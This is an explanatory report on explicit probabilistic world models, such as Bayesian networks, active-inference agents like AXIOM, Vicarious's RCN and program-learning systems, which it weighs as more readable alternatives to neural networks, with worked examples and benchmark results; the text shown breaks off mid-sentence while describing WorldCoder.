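# Explicit probabilistic world models as readable alternatives to neural networks

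## What an explicit world model is, and what reading one means

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents how its surroundings work and predicts what happens next. An explicit probabilistic world model lists variables, specifies which ones depend directly on which others, and gives a set of probabilities for each dependence. A neural network can hold the same kind of knowledge, but as millions or billions of unnamed numerical weights set by an automatic training procedure. Some researchers in AI and AI safety favour the explicit form because a person can read it. Others reply that such models are readable only while people choose and name their parts, and stop being readable once a machine learns the parts at scale from raw experience.

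The idea of a world model is older than AI. *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU used a hand-built model of blocks on a table to answer questions about them. Such models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Deep learning revived the idea in a learned form, which made it harder to tell whether a system has a world model at all. Researchers from Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, although anyone with a consistent street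 map could have found a detour. This was one network trained for one task, and larger networks may differ. But the researchers had to infer from the network's failures that it lacked a consistent map, whereas they could have checked an explicit model by reading it.

### A wet pavement, with numbers

A generative model specifies how hidden causes produce observations, so running it forward simulates data. Its latent variables are the quantities that the system must infer because they never appear in the data. The posterior is the probability distribution over these variables given the observations. Inference means computing the posterior, exactly or approximately.

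The most familiar explicit form is the Bayesian network: a directed graph without cycles in which each variable has a probability table or function given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. The standard example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, draws five variables. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on; rain and sprinkler each influence whether the pavement gets wet; a wet pavement is likely to be slippery. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only by way of the variables in between. The graph lets one write the probability of any complete state of affairs as a product of small pieces:

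P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Four seasons and four yes-or-no variables give 64 possible states, so a full table would need 63 independent numbers, while the product needs only 17.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. To keep the sums short, spring and summer share one row and autumn and winter another.

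| Season | Probability | Chance of rain | Chance the sprinkler is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring or summer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Autumn or winter | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Averaging over the seasons gives the probability of each combination of rain and sprinkler. For instance, the probability of rain with the sprinkler on is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.08. The last step is to multiply each combination's probability by the chance that the combination wets the pavement.

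| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of the combination | Chance of a wet pavement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.080 |
| Yes | Off | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.288 |
| No | On | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.176 |
| No | Off | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

Before anyone looks at the pavement, the probability of rain is 0.08 + 0.32, or 40%. Someone then sees that the pavement is wet. The products add up to 0.544, and the rows with rain contribute 0.368 of that, so the posterior probability of rain is 0.368 / 0.544, about 68%. When the observer also notices that the sprinkler is on, only the two rows consistent with that remain, and the probability of rain falls to 0.080 / 0.256, about 31%.

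The probability of rain drops for two reasons. The sprinkler accounts for the water, so the water is no longer much evidence of rain (statisticians call this explaining away). A running sprinkler also suggests spring or summer, when rain is rarer. The two effects can be separated by considering what would happen if the observer had switched the sprinkler on by hand, since its being on would then not be evidence about the season. Pearl represents such an action by deleting the arrow from season to sprinkler, dropping the matching factor from the product and fixing the sprinkler at "on". The probability of rain then stays at 40% until the observer sees the wet pavement, which raises it to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.48), about 45%. Explaining away therefore lowers the probability from 68% to 45%, and the evidence about the season lowers it further to 31%.

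A graph that supports the second kind of question is a causal graph. Its arrows also specify what would change if someone set a variable from outside. A Bayesian network need not have this property, since its arrows may only record which variables help predict which others. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* requires that the probability of each variable given its parents be the same whether one observes the parents or intervenes on them. An arrow from a light to its switch would fail this condition, because a dark light is evidence about the switch's position when one merely observes it, but not when one has just unscrewed the bulb.

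### The same model as a program

A probabilistic program is computer code that makes random choices and so defines a generative model. The pavement fits into a few lines, where `flip(p)` comes out true with probability p:

```
season    = choose("spring", "summer", "autumn", "winter")
warm      = season in ("spring", "summer")
rain      = flip(0.2 if warm else 0.6)
sprinkler = flip(0.5 if warm else 0.1)

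if rain and sprinkler:  wet = True
elif rain:              wet = flip(0.9)
elif sprinkler:         wet = flip(0.8)
else:                   wet = False

slippery  = flip(0.7 if wet else 0.1)

observe(wet and sprinkler)
return rain
```

The simplest inference method here is to run the program many times and discard every run that contradicts the observation. Out of 10,000 runs, about 2,560 would end with a wet pavement and the sprinkler on, and it would have rained in about 800 of those, which gives the same 31%. Practical systems use more sophisticated methods, but the answer means the same thing. Programs can also contain loops and recursion, so unlike a fixed graph of five nodes, they can describe situations in which the number of objects is uncertain.

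Suppose we generate a million records from this program and train a neural network on them to estimate the chance of rain from the state of the pavement and the sprinkler. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. For a wet pavement with the sprinkler on, the trained network would also output about 31%, but no single weight would necessarily correspond to rain in winter or to the effect of the sprinkler on the ground. Pearl says that a Bayesian network models the environment, whereas a neural network models the process of reasoning about it. He claims that a practical benefit of the Bayesian network is that it can be repaired locally. If the sprinkler breaks, we delete the arrows at its node; if somebody puts a tent over the pavement, we delete the arrow from rain to wetness.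 The rest of the model stays the same and doesn't need retraining.

### Learning code, inference code and contents

In the pavement example, a person wrote everything, including every probability. Systems that learn are different, and arguments about whether they are readable easily go wrong unless they distinguish three parts of such a system. The learning code changes the model in response to data. The inference code uses the model to answer a question or choose an action. The learned contents are what the learning code has produced so far.

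| System | Learning code | Inference code | Learned contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Fits the probability tables to data; may also search for the graph | Computes posteriors, exactly or by simulation | The numbers, and the graph if a search found it |
| Probabilistic program | Adjusts the numbers; may also search for new code | Sampling or another general solver | The numbers, and any code the search found |
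| Neural network | Changes the weights in small steps that reduce error | Runs inputs through the layers | The weights |

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes draws the same distinction for brains in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). He proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out useless to its owner and becomes useful only through learning within a lifetime. On his account, genes supply those regions with learning algorithms, inference algorithms, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as learning rates. All of these could be intricate. Byrnes allows that 50,000 regions of cortex might run 50,000 different learning algorithms, but he would still say they learn from scratch because their knowledge has to come from experience. The neuroscience is his hypothesis, and he says he is unsure how mainstream it is. The distinction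 holds for machines even if he is wrong about the cortex.

People write the learning and inference code for both neural networks and Bayesian networks, and others can review it as they would any software. The dispute is therefore about the learned contents. Explicit models vary greatly in how much of their content is learned. An expert may supply the graph and all the numbers, draw the graph and let data fill in the tables, or leave both to the machine. *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-Ended Learning Agents* (Da Costa, 2024) is an example of the most fully learned kind. It proposes an agent that would learn the structure of a sparse Bayesian network (one with few arrows for its size) and refine it through its own exploration. Da Costa claims only that the resulting world model "may be" interpretable. The readability of the pavement network is weak evidence of how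 readable such a model would be.

The boundary between inference code and the model's contents can also move. Pearl points out that exact updating in general networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, and that practitioners use approximations when exact updating takes too much computation. One modern approximation is amortized inference, which trains a neural network to output an approximate posterior without running a new inference procedure for each observation. A system built this way has an explicit model and a separate set of unlabelled weights that perform much of the inference.

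### What it means to read the contents

Structural interpretability means that a person can follow how the parts of a model fit together and affect one another. Naming interpretability means that a person can tell what each part stands for in the world. The pavement network has both. If its five names are replaced with V1 to V5, every calculation above still gives the same result. A reader can still see that V2 and V3 both feed into V4, but can no longer tell that the network is about rain. John Wentworth (2022) argues from this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the apparent meaning comes from the labels. Conversely, researchers may find a unit in a neural network that responds to trees, and so be able to name it, without knowing how the rest of the network uses it. This report calls a model readable when it is interpretable in both ways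 to a competent human reader.

Tracing a single conclusion requires less than understanding the whole model. Checking the 31% takes only a few entries from the tables, and the trace might be just as short in a far larger model. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints reaches any one of them after about twenty yes-or-no tests. A patient person can follow those tests but would still have little idea of what the tree does with other inputs. The trace may be enough for an auditor examining one refused loan, but not for someone who wants to predict what the model will do in a new situation.

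These notions overlap with distinctions in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which discusses systems trained to predict labels and criticizes authors for calling their models interpretable without saying in what sense. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The pavement network is both. A model with ten thousand well-named variables could at best be decomposable, since nobody could run it in their head. Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns what one can prove about training, for example that it converges to a unique solution. This is a property of the learning algorithm, so a model can have it even if nobody can understand the model's contents.

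A model's form guarantees neither simulatability nor decomposability. Lipton's example is linear models, which predict by adding up weighted inputs and which many people consider the standard case of transparency. A linear model with too many inputs is not simulatable. Matching a neural network's accuracy often requires heavily engineered inputs, which make the model non-decomposable because they mean nothing to a reader. The weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Lipton adds that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. Researchers still use his scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three notions and limits the depth of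 its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

### Why an overseer would want to read one

The most important case for AI safety is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle roughly the range of problems that people can. Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes the human brain as running a yet-to-be-invented form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a world model and uses it to find plans that its reward function favours. Suppose programmers build such a machine and want it to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. The concept "cure Alzheimer's" would be somewhere in a large, unlabelled world model, so the programmers couldn't simply write code that refers to it. An overseer checking the machine's plans would have the same problem, because the concepts those plans rely on, including the patient, the drug and the overseer, would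 be unlabelled too. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* imagines tools that would solve only this problem. They would let people see what an AGI knows and add or remove concepts in its world model, even if the rest of the system stayed opaque.

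## The view that explicit structure is readable by construction

Designers can help that overseer by fixing what the parts of the world model mean before learning starts. If they reserve one variable for an object's colour and another for its position, a person can look both up later, whatever values the system has learned. The active-inference school around the neuroscientist Karl Friston builds AI systems on this principle and does much of this work at the company VERSES. Vicarious, a company later acquired by Alphabet's robotics business Intrinsic, applied the principle to computer vision. Both groups claim that people can query a model's beliefs directly if its latent variables have fixed roles and its uncertainty is explicit.

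### Beliefs that a person can look up

Active inference is a framework in which an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce the expected mismatch between its generative model and what it observes. A "belief" here is a probability distribution over latent variables, such as the 68% chance of rain once someone has seen the wet pavement. The basic measure of mismatch is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the data. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, splits it into two parts:

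surprisal = −log P(data) = complexity − accuracy

Complexity measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, the distribution before the data came in. Accuracy is the average log-probability of the data under the posterior. The pavement model gave a wet pavement a probability of 0.544, so the surprisal is 0.61 in natural logarithms. This equals the complexity of 0.48, which comes from the shift in beliefs about rain and sprinkler, minus the accuracy of −0.13. When an agent uses an approximate posterior, researchers call complexity minus accuracy the variational free energy. It can never fall below the surprisal, and lowering it brings the approximate posterior closer to the exact one.

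Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, including Friston, argue in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) that this design also makes an AI explainable. They write that committing to a generative model at one level "dissolves the explainability problem", because people then have direct access to the agent's beliefs and how it updates them. A typical model consists of a few labelled arrays. A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and B gives the probability of moving from one state to another. C lists the outcomes the agent prefers, D holds its initial beliefs, and E holds its prior leaning towards particular courses of action. An auditor can look at C to see what the agent is trying to bring about, whereas an ordinary neural network has no separate array for this.

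They also object that most machine-learning systems do not represent uncertainty about their own weights and so cannot provide a confidence level for a recommendation. In an active-inference model, the probabilities measure confidence, and a separate "precision" term sets how much weight each source of evidence gets.

Their proposed architecture would go further and have the machine describe itself. It has three levels. The lowest selects outward actions, the middle treats the lowest level's conclusions as data and controls attention, and the top tracks where attention is directed. A large language model would turn the resulting beliefs into ordinary sentences. As a proof of concept, they point to an earlier model by Smith and colleagues (2019) that could report its own emotional states.

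This argument is about design and is not backed by an experiment. The factors in these models have labels because a person wrote them, so it is unclear who would label factors that a machine adds later. Albarracin and colleagues promise auditability only to users who are fluent in such models. The language-model interface would help everyone else, but it puts a large set of unlabelled weights between the reader and the model's beliefs, and its sentences could misreport those beliefs. An expert could still check the sentences against the arrays.

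Maxwell Ramstead, another co-author, has since argued with Pattisapu and colleagues, in *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (2025), that people's spoken explanations of their own behaviour are one of the least reliable forms of data. They want understanding to rest instead on units that people and machines share. People think in terms of objects that have properties and act on one another, so a machine whose model consists of such objects should produce explanations that people can follow. If this is right, it helps with naming interpretability, because the machine's concepts would match ones people already have words for. However, the white paper is a company's case for its own approach, and its examples are physical systems such as thrown rocks. A concept such as "cure Alzheimer's" has no position or shape, and it is unclear which simple physical models could be combined to represent it.

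### How a recursive cortical network finds a letter

Vicarious based its case on a working vision system. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (Dileep George and colleagues, *Science*, 2017) introduced the recursive cortical network (RCN), a generative model of images whose structure is partly based on the visual cortex.

Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) explains why the company did not use a neural generative model such as a variational autoencoder, which learns to describe images with a small set of numbers called latent variables. A variational autoencoder comes with a fast inference network, but that network can only do the kind of inference it was trained for, so filling in a different missing part of the image would require a new network. Researchers also judge these models mainly by a bound on the probability they assign to the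 data, which gives little reason to care whether the latent variables mean anything. Vicarious was willing to accept a somewhat worse bound in exchange for interpretable latent variables.

*A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) describes the structure using the outline of a square. The top node stands for the square. Below it are four corner features, each made up of four short line segments. Every feature is a yes-or-no variable. Pooling variables between the layers of features each select one variant of a feature, such as the same line segment shifted slightly to the left, so the network can recognize a corner that has moved or tilted a little.

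Lateral connections between neighbouring pools specify which choices of variant are compatible, so that the contour stays continuous. Without them, each pool would choose its variant independently, and the segments could shift in different directions and break the outline. When two larger features share a part, each gets its own copy of that part with its own lateral connections, so a corner can bend differently in a square than in a letter.

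The contours don't represent colour or texture. A separate surface model does, using a grid of patches that covers the image. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike unless a contour runs between them. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, justify the separation by pointing out that people recognize a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one. They also cite image compression, where researchers split pictures into outlines and textures, and the visual cortex, where some columns of cells respond to contours and others to surfaces.

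Inference works by message passing. Each node repeatedly sends its neighbours estimates of how likely they are to be on, based on the messages it has received from its other neighbours. George and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with three features and three pixels. Feature *a* turns on the first two pixels, *b* turns on all three, and *c* turns on the last two. Suppose all three pixels are on. In the first forward pass, every feature receives full support from its pixels, so all three features look likely. The features then send messages back down, and each pixel divides its support among them, giving more to those that are more likely to be on. Since *b* alone accounts for all three pixels, *a* and *c* lose their support. This is the same explaining away that lowered the probability of rain when the sprinkler was found to be on.

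In a full image, the forward pass proposes objects, including some false ones, such as a "v" among the strokes of a larger letter. The backward pass checks the strongest proposals against the image, and the competition removes the false ones. The result is a set of objects, each with its parts and pixels. A person can see why the network reported an A by following the active nodes down from the letter to its corners and line segments. The network's result is only approximate, because message passing isn't guaranteed to reach the right solution in a graph with loops, and RCN has many. The network may therefore misread an image even when its model of letters is correct.

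How much of this did the machine learn?

| Part of RCN | What the designers fixed | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Contour hierarchy | Alternating layers of features and pools; positive weights only | The contour features |
| Lateral connections | Their place between pools; separate copies for each parent | Which choices are compatible |
| Surface model | Neighbouring patches vary smoothly except at contours | The parameters of the surface nodes |
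| Inference | The message-passing rules and their schedule | Nothing |

Vicarious tested RCN on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to block automated programs. It reports that one model solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. A CAPTCHA scheme counts as ineffective once a program can solve 1% of its puzzles. Tuning the model to a single style raised accuracy to as much as 90%. According to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*, the reCAPTCHA result took five training examples per character. On a separate benchmark of text in photographs, RCN outperformed deep neural networks while using 300 times less training data. Vicarious also found that a convolutional network trained on CAPTCHAs failed when the letters were slightly further apart, but RCN did not.

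These figures measure recognition, and a system can recognize letters well without its internal workings being readable. They do show that a model with designed parts could match or beat the neural networks of its day on real images. Vicarious attributes the small training sets to "scaffolding", the structure that the designers put in before training. George and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the more an algorithm assumes, the easier learning becomes, but the fewer problems the algorithm can solve. The assumptions about contours and surfaces also allow a reader to identify a given node as part of an outline. Extending the approach to a domain without contours would therefore require new assumptions and a new interpretation of the nodes.

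### Building blocks for things that move

RCN works on still images. An agent also needs to predict what will happen next, and Da Costa uses a pool table to explain how a readable model might do so. A ball's whole path across the table is complicated, but the ball simply rolls in a straight line between walls and bounces when it hits one. A switching linear dynamical system has a simple linear equation of motion for each of these situations, and a discrete variable that records which situation the ball is in. A person can read each equation separately. In the *recurrent* version, the ball's position influences the switch, so the equation changes when the ball reaches a wall.

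Da Costa attributes the readability of his models to their sparsity and to arrows that encode causal relationships. But he writes that explicit models such as probabilistic programs are not always easy to interpret, and that neural networks inside the equations would also make a model hard to read.

*Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general recipe. It uses switching linear systems for continuous quantities and hidden Markov models for discrete ones. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state switches between a fixed set of values, each of which makes some observations more likely than others. The recipe fixes most of the structure and searches over only four settings: how many time steps the model covers, how many levels of abstraction it has, how many separate factors (such as position and colour) it tracks,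 and how many orders of motion (velocity, acceleration and so on) it includes. Searching over all possible graphs would be infeasible, because ten variables allow more than a trillion directed graphs without cycles, even when graphs that differ only in how the variables are labelled are counted as one.

In their table of the field's current state, Da Costa and colleagues mark interpretability as achieved, on the grounds that the models are sparse and hierarchical. This infers readability from a model's form, which Lipton warned against for linear models. The table also marks scaling and structure learning as only partly achieved and lists safety demonstrations as future work. Da Costa and colleagues add that in the robotics and behavioural studies they review, researchers hard-coded the model's structure. Their main example of an agent that learns its own structure is AXIOM.

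### AXIOM, module by module

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) presents an active-inference agent from VERSES that learns to play simple video games from pixels without any neural network. AXIOM consists of four mixture models. A mixture model explains data as coming from one of several components. For example, it might explain adults' heights as coming from one bell curve for women and another for men.

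The slot mixture model finds the objects in each frame, which has 210 by 160 pixels. AXIOM represents each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position. The model assigns every pixel to exactly one "slot". Each slot represents one object as a bell-shaped cluster with its own colour, position, width and height.

The identity mixture model sorts the slots into types by colour and shape. AXIOM applies what it has learned about a type's behaviour to every object of that type, so it doesn't have to learn separately how a new enemy behaves if it looks like the old ones.

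The transition mixture model holds a library of simple motions. Each motion is a linear rule, *next state = D × current state + b*, with its own matrix *D* and offset *b*. Heins and colleagues give "ball in free flight" and "paddle moving left" as examples. All the objects in a game share this library.

The recurrent mixture model selects the motion. It groups past situations into clusters, each of which records a typical combination of an object's state, its distance from the nearest other object, that neighbour's type, the player's action, the reward and the motion that followed. AXIOM finds the cluster that best fits the current situation and uses it to predict the reward and the next motion. Because the clusters include information about the nearest object, a collision can change a ball's course even though each motion rule deals with only one object.

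AXIOM starts small and adds components as it plays. For each new data point, it computes the average log-probability of the data point under each existing component. If the best score is below a threshold, AXIOM creates a new component; otherwise it assigns the data point to the best existing one. The threshold is log *p*₀ + log α, where *p*₀ is the probability of the data point under an empty component and α sets how readily the model grows. In an invented example where the best score is −9 and log *p*₀ is −6, AXIOM creates a new component if α = 0.1, because the threshold is about −8.3, but not if α = 0.01, which lowers the threshold to about −10.6. Each module also has a maximum number of components.

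On its own, this rule would produce a separate cluster for nearly every event. AXIOM therefore tries to merge recurrent clusters every 500 frames, using Bayesian model reduction. It generates artificial data from its model, tests possible merges on them, and keeps a merge only if it lowers the expected free energy of the predictions about reward and the next motion. Several clusters that each record a loss of points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen can then become one general rule.

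AXIOM plans by simulating between 64 and 512 possible futures and scoring the action sequences behind them by expected free energy. A plan scores better if it is expected to earn more points or yield more information about the recurrent clusters. Early in training, AXIOM's actions yield a lot of information. As the model improves, they yield less, and expected points come to dominate the score.

### Scores on ten games

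Heins and colleagues built ten games for the test with the help of a large language model. Each agent played each game for 10,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. They compared their agent with two neural systems known for learning from little data: BBF, which learns which actions lead to reward without using a world model, and DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of total reward over the ten seeds, as reported in the first version of the paper (May 2025).

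| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
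| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |

Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matches or beats both rivals in every game. But in their results, AXIOM has the lowest average of the three in Cross and Drive. It has the highest average in six games, by a wide margin in four of them (Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt), and it ties for first in Aviate and Jump.

Without merging, AXIOM's score falls from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, so the general rules that merging produces matter a great deal in those games. In Cross, merging hurts performance because it discourages exploration too early. When the researchers set by hand the distance at which two objects count as interacting, AXIOM scores −18 in Cross and −22 in Drive, beating both rivals, but someone has to tune that distance for each game.

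AXIOM is also far smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating the model takes 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3, but planning, which BBF does not need, adds 252 to 534 milliseconds.

The games suit AXIOM's built-in assumptions very well. Each sprite has a single colour, objects follow continuous paths, and they interact only occasionally. Heins and colleagues chose simple graphics to study how the agent models motion. They also confirm that the neural baselines improve with more than 10,000 steps in the games where they had seemed to learn nothing. The experiment is good evidence that correct assumptions about objects greatly reduce the data an agent needs. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary video, where a person's shirt and trousers may look like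 two objects and a shadow like a third.

### What a reader can look up in AXIOM

Heins and colleagues claim that people can interpret AXIOM's latent variables and parameters directly, in terms such as shape, colour and position. This is true of the slots. Each slot is a list of numbers, and two fixed matrices determine which entries represent its position, colour and size. Learning never changes these matrices, so an entry that represents horizontal position on the first frame still does on the last. The object types are nearly as clear, since each has an average colour and size. A reader has to supply names such as "paddle", but can do so by glancing at the screen.

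The motion library takes more work to interpret. Every rule has the same form, which makes the library structurally interpretable, but AXIOM does not name the rules. A label such as "ball in free flight" is a person's interpretation of a matrix.

The recurrent clusters are the hardest to read, and they contain most of what AXIOM has learned about how a game works. For the game Impact, Heins and colleagues plot the clusters on a map of the screen and colour them by expected reward. A red patch at the bottom marks where the player loses points by missing the ball. The plot is easy to understand, but it shows only where each cluster lies and what reward it predicts. To predict AXIOM's next move, a reader also needs the other quantities each cluster depends on, which are the neighbouring object, the distance to it and the player's action. Researchers make similar plots for units in neural networks.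 AXIOM's advantage is that every quantity entering a cluster already has a name, so a patient reader can list all the conditions under which the cluster applies.

A better test of readability is whether a person can find the right part and change it. Heins and colleagues changed the shape or colour of every object after 5,000 steps. AXIOM still performed well with new shapes because it assigned the objects to the right types. With new colours, it created new types and had to relearn how they behave, so its score dipped before recovering. The researchers then gave AXIOM advance information that colours might change and had it match objects by shape alone, which restored its performance. This repair resembles Pearl's deletion of a single arrow when the sprinkler breaks. It is the paper's strongest evidence that the structure is useful to a person, but the people who made the repair had also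 designed the system, and the main text reports no test in which outsiders tried to predict AXIOM's behaviour or find a fault in it.

In Lipton's terms, AXIOM comes close to being decomposable, but with at least 300,000 parameters it is too large to be simulatable. Merging sharply reduces the number of active clusters during training, and Heins and colleagues say this makes the agent's decisions transparent. Fewer clusters are easier to survey, but the paper leaves open the empirical question of how few a person would need to follow the agent's play.

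The main limitation Heins and colleagues acknowledge is that they engineered the core priors themselves, both the assumption that the world consists of objects and the choice of properties an object has. They hope future versions will infer such priors from data, which they expect to be necessary for games like Minecraft. This could make the model less readable. Position and colour have names in AXIOM because the designers fixed the matrices that define them. If a future version learned those matrices, someone would have to work out what each entry stood for.

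### Active inference on harder images

Work from 2026 suggests that most of the school's agents still operate in much simpler worlds. De Vries argues that active inference suits robots, partly because message passing can stop early when time or power runs short and still return a usable answer, but he presents no benchmark comparisons. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual tests of active inference as low-dimensional. Earlier agents played games like Pong on grids of 5 by 6 or 8 by 4 cells. The paper offers a harder version with continuous motion, noise and an optional greyscale camera view.

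Their agent tracks the ball and bat with an explicit state of 15 numbers, including positions and velocities, and the designers wrote the equations of motion. To play from images, however, it relies on a pretrained neural network that converts each frame into four numbers: two for the ball's position, one for the bat's and one that signals a collision. The layer sizes that Kaul and colleagues give imply about 41,000 parameters for a 16-by-16 image and 533,000 for a 64-by-64 one. A person can look up the agent's estimate of the ball's position, but would have to interpret the network to find out why it led to that estimate when the picture is blurred.

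## The view that world models should be written as programs

If designers fix the meaning of every variable in advance, a model can contain only the variables they thought of. Researchers in probabilistic programming prefer to fix the language in which models are written instead. A machine can then write world models that nobody planned, and a person who knows the language can still follow them.

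The commenter xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, made this case in the 2022 discussion under Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. According to xuan, learned programs often have uninformative variable names, but their structure stays readable because researchers design the space of candidate programs around concepts people understand. For example, a grammar for describing time series lets a reader check whether a learned description contains a cycle, a steady trend or a sudden change. xuan suggested that language models might supply better names, since researchers were already using them to restore meaning to deliberately obscured code. xuan thought readable structure might reduce performance in low-level vision, but not in tasks such as working out how the parts of a piece of furniture fit together.

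Gwern, another commenter, proposed the maxim that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful. The reply cited three large simulators: the Unity game engine, Pixar's image renderer RenderMan, and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread. No single person understands any of them in full, yet they are useful and far more interpretable than learned neural models. The examples are good evidence that size alone does not make a model unreadable. But people wrote these simulators and chose the names and divisions as they went. xuan conceded that program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, was still in its infancy at doing the same, and Steven Byrnes doubted that a model of the whole world would still be readable.

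### Letters as pen movements

xuan's other example was Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, applied to handwritten characters. BPL represents a character as a small probabilistic program for drawing it.

The program first chooses how many strokes the character has and how many simpler movements make up each stroke. It draws each movement from a library, with probabilities that depend on the previous movement, and sets its shape and size. It then places each stroke either independently or at the start, at the end or somewhere along an earlier one. These choices define a type, such as the letter A. To produce one example of the type, the program adds some wobble to the pen's path, warps the whole character slightly and simulates the flow of ink. The full model is a product,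 with one pair of factors for each example:

P(type, examples, images) = P(type) × ∏ P(example | type) × P(image | example)

Given an image of a new character, BPL infers programs that could have drawn it. Fast image-processing methods propose several candidates, and a search refines the most promising ones. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL refits these programs to the second image and computes how probable that image is under them.

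Lake and colleagues tested this on characters from a collection of 1,623 across 50 writing systems. The task in each trial was to find the match for one image of an unfamiliar character among 20 candidates, so random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

| Who or what chose | Error rate |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed for this kind of task | 8.0% |
| BPL without its learned knowledge of how examples vary | 11.0% |
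| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |

In another test, people and BPL each drew new examples of a character after seeing it once, and judges tried to identify the machine's drawings. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. Other judges watched films of the characters being drawn stroke by stroke, and they were right 59% of the time. The films are the more relevant test of readability because they show whether BPL's hidden steps, as well as its finished pictures, resemble a person's. On that test, BPL came close to human drawing but didn't quite match it.

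The neural networks in the comparison date from 2015, so the error rates are a poor guide to current ones. The origin of BPL's parts matters more here. The designers decided that characters consist of strokes and relations, and BPL learned its library of movements and its probabilities from 30 alphabets, using pen recordings as well as images. With only five alphabets, its error rate stayed near 4%, while the convolutional network's rose above 22%. A reader can recognize a stroke in BPL because the designers built in the concept and the recordings showed where real strokes begin and end. Few other domains have such recordings of the hidden causes.

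### A program that a language model repairs

Earlier systems that learned world models as programs mostly searched for programs in small, specially designed languages. Large language models remove that restriction because they can write ordinary Python. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) emphasizes that the language model writes the code, which then makes the predictions. The network's unlabelled weights are therefore not used when the finished world model runs.

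*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) introduced one of the first such systems. WorldCoder receives its surroundings as a list of objects, each with a name, a position and sometimes other properties, such as whether a door is locked. It records every transition: the state before an action, the action, the state after it and the reward. It then gives a sample of these records to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which writes a Python program to predict the next state and the reward. WorldCoder runs the program on all the records. If any prediction is wrong, it sends GPT-4 the failures and requests a repair. If the program still fails after 50 repairs, WorldCoder uses the best version so far.

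Each repair creates a new program, so WorldCoder has to decide which one to work on next. It starts with an estimate of how likely each program is to lead to a perfect one:

initial estimate = (1 + 5h) / 7

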